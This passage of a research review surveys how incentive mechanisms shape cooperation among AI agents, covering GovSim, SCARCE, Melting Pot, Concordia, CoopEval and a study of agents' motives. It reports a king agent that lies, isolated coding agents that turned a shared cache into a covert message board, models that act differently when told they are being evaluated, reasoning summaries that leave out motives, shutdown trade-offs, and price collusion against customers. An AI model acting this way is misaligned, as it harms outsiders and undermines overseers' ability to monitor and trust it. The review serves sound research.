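A king that seizes the pool early usually reduces its own total earnings. Suppose the three other agents take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns 5 from the money it took and 15 from its quarter of the remaining $60, a total of 20 in every round. If it takes all $75, it earns 25 once and nothing afterwards. Seizing the pool therefore increases its total earnings only in the last round. In surviving runs that Borah examined, GPT-4o and o3 kings generally took little at first and a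 large share at the end. GPT-4o-mini kings took 96% of what remained on average, and their groups lasted one round.

Poor forecasting doesn't fully explain the collapses either. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini always chose a sustainable amount, and all six models in the table chose the better long-term strategy at least 92% of the time. Borah concludes that the powerful agent's behaviour, not weak reasoning, caused the collapses. The evidence includes a strong correlation between the king's share and the pool's survival time (r = −0.93), though this is partly arithmetic, since a king that takes more leaves less to regrow. The tests do show that a model can identify the sustainable choice and still not make it when it holds power.

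Monitoring did little to help agents that had no way to respond. o4-mini always spotted a king's false announcement when Borah tested it, but its groups still collapsed after an average of 1.2 rounds under a king that could lie.

### Taxes and a learned planner

Power over a resource can also serve the group if whoever holds it aims to maximise the group's total. In GovSim, a planner could tax each fish caught above the safe share. An agent that takes an extra fish from a full lake ends up 0.6 ahead, so a tax just above 0.6 makes the extra fish unprofitable if the other four agents receive the money. If all five share the money, the agent gets a fifth of the tax back, so the tax must exceed 0.75.

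The right tax changes with the stock. When the group is letting a depleted lake recover, the fish left in the water may double in number several times before anyone catches them, so taking one early deprives the group of more fish later. In the last round, leaving a fish has no value, so the tax has no purpose. A fixed tax would correct the incentive only in some rounds, whereas a planner that forecasts the stock could adjust the tax.

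Researchers have trained planners to set such rules. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues trained simulated workers and a tax planner together, but they aimed to balance productivity and equality, not to preserve a stock. In 2025, Raphael Koster and colleagues trained a planner that distributed resources from a common pool to people, who then chose how much to return. The planner gave more when the pool was fuller and temporarily gave less to people who had returned little. In Ostrom's terms, it combined a rule fitted to the stock with a limited sanction, so it addressed both forecasting and free-riding. Language-model agents might respond differently than people did.

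### Rules that emerge during coding work

Agents also make rules without being asked. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated turned a shared software cache into a message board. The agents invented signals such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments.

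SCARCE (Shared Compute Arena for Coding Agents) studies such behaviour under controlled conditions. Five agents each rebuild a series of programs from working copies and documentation, without seeing the source code. They can run and test programs only on a single shared computer. To get time on it, they bid credits, exchange private messages and vote on the order of use. In the basic version, each agent has 1,000 credits and 25 minutes per task, and the experiment lasts up to four tasks. Unlike a fish stock, computing time doesn't regrow, and using it now doesn't reduce the future supply. The agents therefore have no stock to forecast and only need to decide who goes next.

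The instructions made bids the main basis for that decision, but agents added rules of their own. Some agreed to take turns or gave up a better slot to honour an earlier promise. One explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." Kumar and colleagues used language models to label such behaviour and found that Opus 5, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 made a concession in return for a later one in 13–21% of rounds. Of four older or smaller models, three never did this and one did it in 4% of rounds.

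Lasting arrangements depended on memory. GLM-5.3 agents formed coalitions in 27% of rounds when they could remember earlier interactions and never when they could not. For three of the models, coalitions favoured a partner over another agent with a similar claim in 2–6% of rounds. Some arrangements later broke down into bidding wars. In one test with GLM-5.3, a single agent started with 500 extra credits, but this gave it only a temporary advantage. It won the first slot in 45% of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its budget left, and in 11% once it had less than a third.

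These rules resemble parts of Ostrom's list because users helped make them and remembered who had kept a promise. But a coalition can also let its members take more than their share, leaving less for agents outside it. Kumar and colleagues did not establish whether the rules improved the group's results or test whether agents would develop sanctions against members that broke the rules.

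## How are the designs tested, and which works best in direct comparison?

Researchers testing whether an incentive design helps a group must choose a measure of success and the partners the agents will face. Both choices can change which design looks best.

### What researchers measure

Total reward is enough to judge a single learning agent. For a group whose members have conflicting interests, Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number is adequate, and they introduced four. Efficiency, also called collective return, is the sum of everyone's rewards. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

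equality = 1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all i and j) / (2N × total reward)

where R_i is agent i's reward. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, agents that harvest at a steady rate score about 500, while agents that strip the orchard in the first 100 steps score about 50. Peace is the average number of steps that agents spend in play, rather than sitting out after another agent has tagged them. Studies of shared resources often add survival, the number of rounds before the stock collapses.

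Two of these measures give the following results in the standard example:

| Outcome | Average payoff | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 tokens | 32 | 1 |
| All four contribute 15 tokens | 29 | 1 |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 29 | 0.87 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 1 |

The average is 29 whether one agent free-rides completely or all four hold back a quarter of their tokens. Measuring equality distinguishes these cases, but a group in which nobody contributes also scores perfectly. The same problem appeared in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), where inequality was lowest after a collapse because nobody got anything. Reporting several measures together is safer. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), for example, reports the share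 of cooperators, the average resources and the Gini coefficient.

Du and colleagues found that researchers agree on the importance of collective return but not on how to measure cooperativeness. Many use a measure that fits only one game or method, such as the waste cleaned in Clean Up or the number of gifts sent. Reported results also vary substantially for the same algorithm on the same task. Ranking two designs by comparing numbers from separate studies is therefore risky.

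### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can come to rely on each other's habits. In the standard example, an agent that always contributes earns 32 with three copies of itself but only 8 with three free-riders. Testing it only with copies would miss this weakness. *Melting Pot 2.0* therefore tests trained agents in a familiar world with unfamiliar partners. Each combination of a world and a set of partners is a scenario. The original suite, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* has more than 250.

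Melting Pot tests agents in two roles. Residents are the majority and have to keep cooperation going when outsiders join, while visitors are the minority and have to adapt to how the others already behave. The two roles can favour opposite behaviour. In the standard example, three residents each earn 4 more if all three contribute than if all three withhold, whether or not the visitor contributes. A lone visitor earns 12 more by withholding, whatever the residents do. Because Melting Pot scores agents by their own average reward, an agent can score higher in a visitor scenario by free-riding.

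A reanalysis of a contest based on Melting Pot suggests that high scores were weak evidence of cooperation. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round used 51 scenarios that the organisers had held back. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each entry was to have each of seven abilities, such as reciprocating or following conventions, by comparing its scores in scenarios that did and didn't call for that ability. The top entries tended to do especially well in scenarios that called for none of the seven, while some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocating and following conventions. The winner used a policy hand-written for each world. The ability estimates are rough because some abilities mattered in only a few scenarios.

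The Concordia contest of 2024 applied the same approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 25 teams, each of which wrote the code around the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. In one type of scenario, everyone's wages rise if enough workers strike, but each worker can keep earning by working while the others strike. The score depended on how many agents in the group cooperated, which removes the reward for exploiting generous partners.

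The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 14 scenarios the teams had not seen. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline. Agents lost 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required skills such as persuading others or discouraging antisocial behaviour, which a group needs to deal with free-riders. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so some designs may have fitted those too closely. Gemma 2 is also far weaker than current models.

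### Cross-play and replicator dynamics

Cross-play tests every combination of models to find which ones exploit which others. But a plain average over these match-ups assumes that all the models are equally common. If users switch to the models that earn the most, the mix will change, and so will the amount of cooperation. Replicator dynamics simulates this by increasing the population share of models that earn more than average and reducing the share of those that earn less.

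In an example prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator on average, whatever the mix of cooperators and defectors, so cooperators die out.

Now let each pair continue with probability 0.8 after every round. Some agents are reciprocators, which cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. The rest always defect. The first round carries a fifth of the weight in the average payoff, so a reciprocator that meets a defector averages 0.8 and the defector averages 1.4. Each type's payoff then depends on the mix:

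| Share of reciprocators | Reciprocator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 1.88 | 1.36 |

From an even split, reciprocators spread until everyone cooperates, and the average payoff rises from 1.3 to 2. On a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation, the score rises from 0.3 to 1. But if reciprocators start at 10%, they disappear and the score falls to 0. A high score after replicator dynamics therefore depends on the starting population as well as the mechanism.

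### Four mechanisms, four games

Tewolde and colleagues used both methods in CoopEval, which compares repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts on the same models and games. The games include the prisoner's dilemma above and a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, so each contributed token returns 0.5 to the player who contributed it. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers get that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets its price plus 2, and the other gets that same price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner while the partner decides whether to share the returns.

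The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two models. The prompt instructed each model to maximise its own total points, left out the games' names, and gave the actions neutral labels.

Under repetition, agents kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed at random every round. One version showed each partner's own recent games, and a longer version also showed the recent games of the agents that partner had met. In both cases the prompt gave a continuation probability of 0.8, well above the 0.5 needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in this public goods game. For mediation and contracts, the agents made proposals, voted on them, and then decided whether to accept the winning one.

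The table scales average payoffs so that 0 is what agents earn when all defect and 1 is what they earn when all cooperate. The last column gives the average across the four games after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of the six models.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
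| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer version | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, and GPT-4o free-rode in about 80% of its public goods decisions. Contracts did best overall, but most of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game, which most directly models free-riding in a group of more than two. In that game, contracts were the only mechanism to recover more than half of the possible gain. Contracts and mediation performed almost equally well in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition beat both in the trust game.

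Even there, one model did much worse than the average. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude earned an average of 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had contributed, while Qwen earned 1.78. The money Claude lost through contract payments went to the other players. Claude's results varied so much between the three runs that a single bad contract could explain its low average. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, but found that the problem usually faded as replicator dynamics removed the models that exploited Claude.

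Under replicator dynamics without a mechanism, the little cooperation there was almost vanished. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that cooperated with each other displaced those that didn't. The researchers could not test reputation this way because an agent's payoff under it depends on a changing series of partners, not a single match-up. The scores near 1 come from a contest among six particular models, so they don't show what would happen if someone introduced a new model built to exploit the winners.

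The ranking changed in a Stag Hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues added as a check. Average payoffs were 3.7 out of 5 without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation, 4.8 with repetition and 4.9 to 5.0 with reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen gained little or nothing from contracts, perhaps because the extra terms were too complicated for them. When players need only assurance that others will cooperate, as in this game, a record of past play may be enough, and a contract may complicate the game unnecessarily.

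### Why equal mechanisms gave unequal results

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of these mechanisms has an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates, although the proof for reputation requires the longer version with an unlimited history. But each also has an equilibrium in which everyone defects. The theorem doesn't establish which equilibrium the agents will reach, and the mechanisms differ in how much each agent has to get right.

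Contracts require the least from the agents, since one well-designed proposal is often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the others did, so an agent that had accepted one of these no longer needed to predict its partners' choices. Players nearly always accepted the contract that won the vote.

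Mediation works only if agents delegate to the mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of proposed mediators made universal delegation an equilibrium, but fewer did in the other two games. GPT-4o and Qwen also often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have served them well. This explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts, and why the gap closed once those two models had lost ground.

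Repetition depends on agents cooperating from the start, but GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected unprovoked in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

The first round went worse under reputation. All the models except the two Geminis free-rode or undercut 50–100% of the time in those same two games, which immediately gave them bad records. When a partner had defected in the previous round, agents defected against it 80–100% of the time. Good records didn't help much, since models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

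Cooperation was lower with the longer reputation record, although theory suggests that knowing whom a partner refused to help, and why, should make reputation work better. In the prisoner's dilemma, average payoffs with the shorter record also fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the probability of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9, even though a longer future should make a good record more valuable. The models were evidently not calculating the value of their reputation in the way the theorem assumes.

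Reputation led to far more cooperation in Zhu and colleagues' study, where recipients could post open messages about donors. In CoopEval, agents saw only a list of past actions, which they had to judge for themselves, and their partners ran different models. CoopEval's poor results for reputation may therefore reflect the form of reputation it tested rather than reputation in general.

### How far the results carry

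Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times. The benchmark includes more than 50,000 decisions, so its broad averages are much more reliable than the result for any one model in one game. But those averages cover only four games, and repetition's score ranges from 0.33 to 0.89 across them. A different choice of games could easily change the order of the top three mechanisms.

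The repeated games also lasted only 15 rounds, with later rounds counting for less, and groups had two or three members. Every action was visible, nobody made accidental errors, and the software enforced contracts for free. Contracts may therefore have a smaller advantage where contributions are hard to observe.

The results may also reflect models' exposure to these games in training. Models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in training data. Hiding a game's name doesn't rule out this effect, because the payoffs are still visible and have appeared in textbooks for decades.

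The results may also depend on the prompts. CoopEval told agents to pursue their own points, so it tests whether a mechanism can make cooperation worthwhile for agents with that goal, not how often the same models would free-ride under an ordinary instruction. In the collective-risk game described earlier, adding a self-interested instruction like CoopEval's eliminated most of the wasteful contributions.

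To save resources, many experiments use copies of one model instead of cross-play, but copies behave unusually alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a programming project, 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch. Copies that always make the same choice either all cooperate or all defect, so none can exploit the others, and a test on copies may exaggerate both success and failure. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model.

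### Concern for others or calculation?

An agent may contribute because it cares about the others or because it expects to gain. The difference matters when the incentives disappear. An agent that calculates will stop contributing once nobody can retaliate or see its record, while one that cares may continue and be exploited. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, propose telling the two motives apart by changing one feature of a situation at a time:

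| What the researcher does | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| Tells the agent that future partners will see its choice | More cooperation suggests calculation |
| Lets it give away something with little later use, such as a task the partner prefers | Giving in a single encounter suggests concern |
| Describes an equally useful partner as closer to the agent | A change suggests concern; no change shows nothing |
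| Makes the partner more or less useful to cooperate with | No change suggests that calculation plays little part; a change could come from either motive |

Each reading depends on an assumption, for example that publicity doesn't change how much an agent cares about its partner. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several tests.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model played an agent that earned credits by completing tasks and paid 10 credits per round to keep running. If its balance fell below zero, it shut down permanently. The agent chose between packages that set both its own tasks and earnings and those of another model. The researchers varied how they described the other model, whether the choice would become public, and what was at stake.

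Sol valued a partner's credits as highly as its own when the prompt called the partner its "continuation", a "fork" of itself, or a model with similar goals. It valued other partners' credits less. It often accepted its own shutdown if its continuation would receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork, even though the prompt described both as the same copy of its context. Perrault and Wilder interpret this difference as concern for partners that seem close. Sol may instead have treated a continuation as itself, in which case it gave up nothing. It was also often willing to let its continuation shut down in return for 100 extra credits, as if the two shared their credits.

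Sol looked more calculating with less similar partners, giving them more credits and more of their preferred tasks when future partners would see its choices. GLM behaved much the same way, though it showed some concern for keeping every kind of partner running.

Fable valued nearly all partners' credits as much as its own, accepted shutdown to keep others running, and changed little when its choices became public. The main exception was a partner that spent its spare credits on video games; Fable was more willing to let that partner shut down. When the prompt said that this was an evaluation, repeated many times and scored by the model's average credits, Sol and GLM became much more selfish. Fable began to favour its own copies over other models, which would raise the total for agents that think as it does.

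From these results, Fable appears to need few incentives to contribute, while Sol appears to respond to them. Perrault and Wilder warn against treating either tendency as fixed, because describing the task or the agent's role differently can change behaviour dramatically. The setting was also obviously artificial. GLM referred to a test or simulation in 19% of its baseline responses and Fable in 4%, while Sol did so in 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. Even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, GLM mentioned it only 46% of the time, so a model may recognise a test far more often than it mentions one.

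A model's explanations can leave out its motives too. When publicity made GLM more cooperative, the shift came mostly from responses that mentioned reputation. But several of Sol's changes in behaviour were almost absent from the summaries of its reasoning, which were all the researchers could see. This weakens one part of CoopEval's evidence, in which a language model classified the reasons agents gave and found that self-interest was the most common. CoopEval also has behavioural evidence, though. The same models defected without a mechanism and cooperated much more once cooperation could benefit them, as one would expect from agents that calculate their own gain. The prompt had told them to do this, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would value without that instruction.

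### Cooperation against outsiders

Grim trigger can sustain a cartel as well as contributions. Suppose four sellers buy a product for 10 and compete every round for 100 customers, each of whom will pay up to 14 and buys from the cheapest seller. If all four charge 14, each earns 100 per round. A seller that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns almost 400 that round. If the others then sell at cost in every later round, it earns nothing more, so undercutting doesn't pay when the continuation probability is at least about 0.75. The free-rider in this case is the seller that offers customers a better price. The cartel has perfect efficiency and equality when only the sellers are measured, but customers pay 400 more per round than they would at cost.

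The traveller's dilemma in CoopEval is a small version of this problem. Two sellers achieve the full cooperative score by both naming the highest price. The game leaves out their customers, so the customers' losses don't count against the result. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation can harm society when the agents disregard everyone outside the group.

Language-model agents reach such agreements easily. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a similar pricing game, where they had identical wholesale costs and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

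Even after every direct channel between them was removed, the selling agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board that listed them. Since copies of a model tend to act alike, some of this matching may not have been strategic. But the board also gave each seller a prompt and accurate record of what every other seller had done, which a group needs to detect a free-rider.
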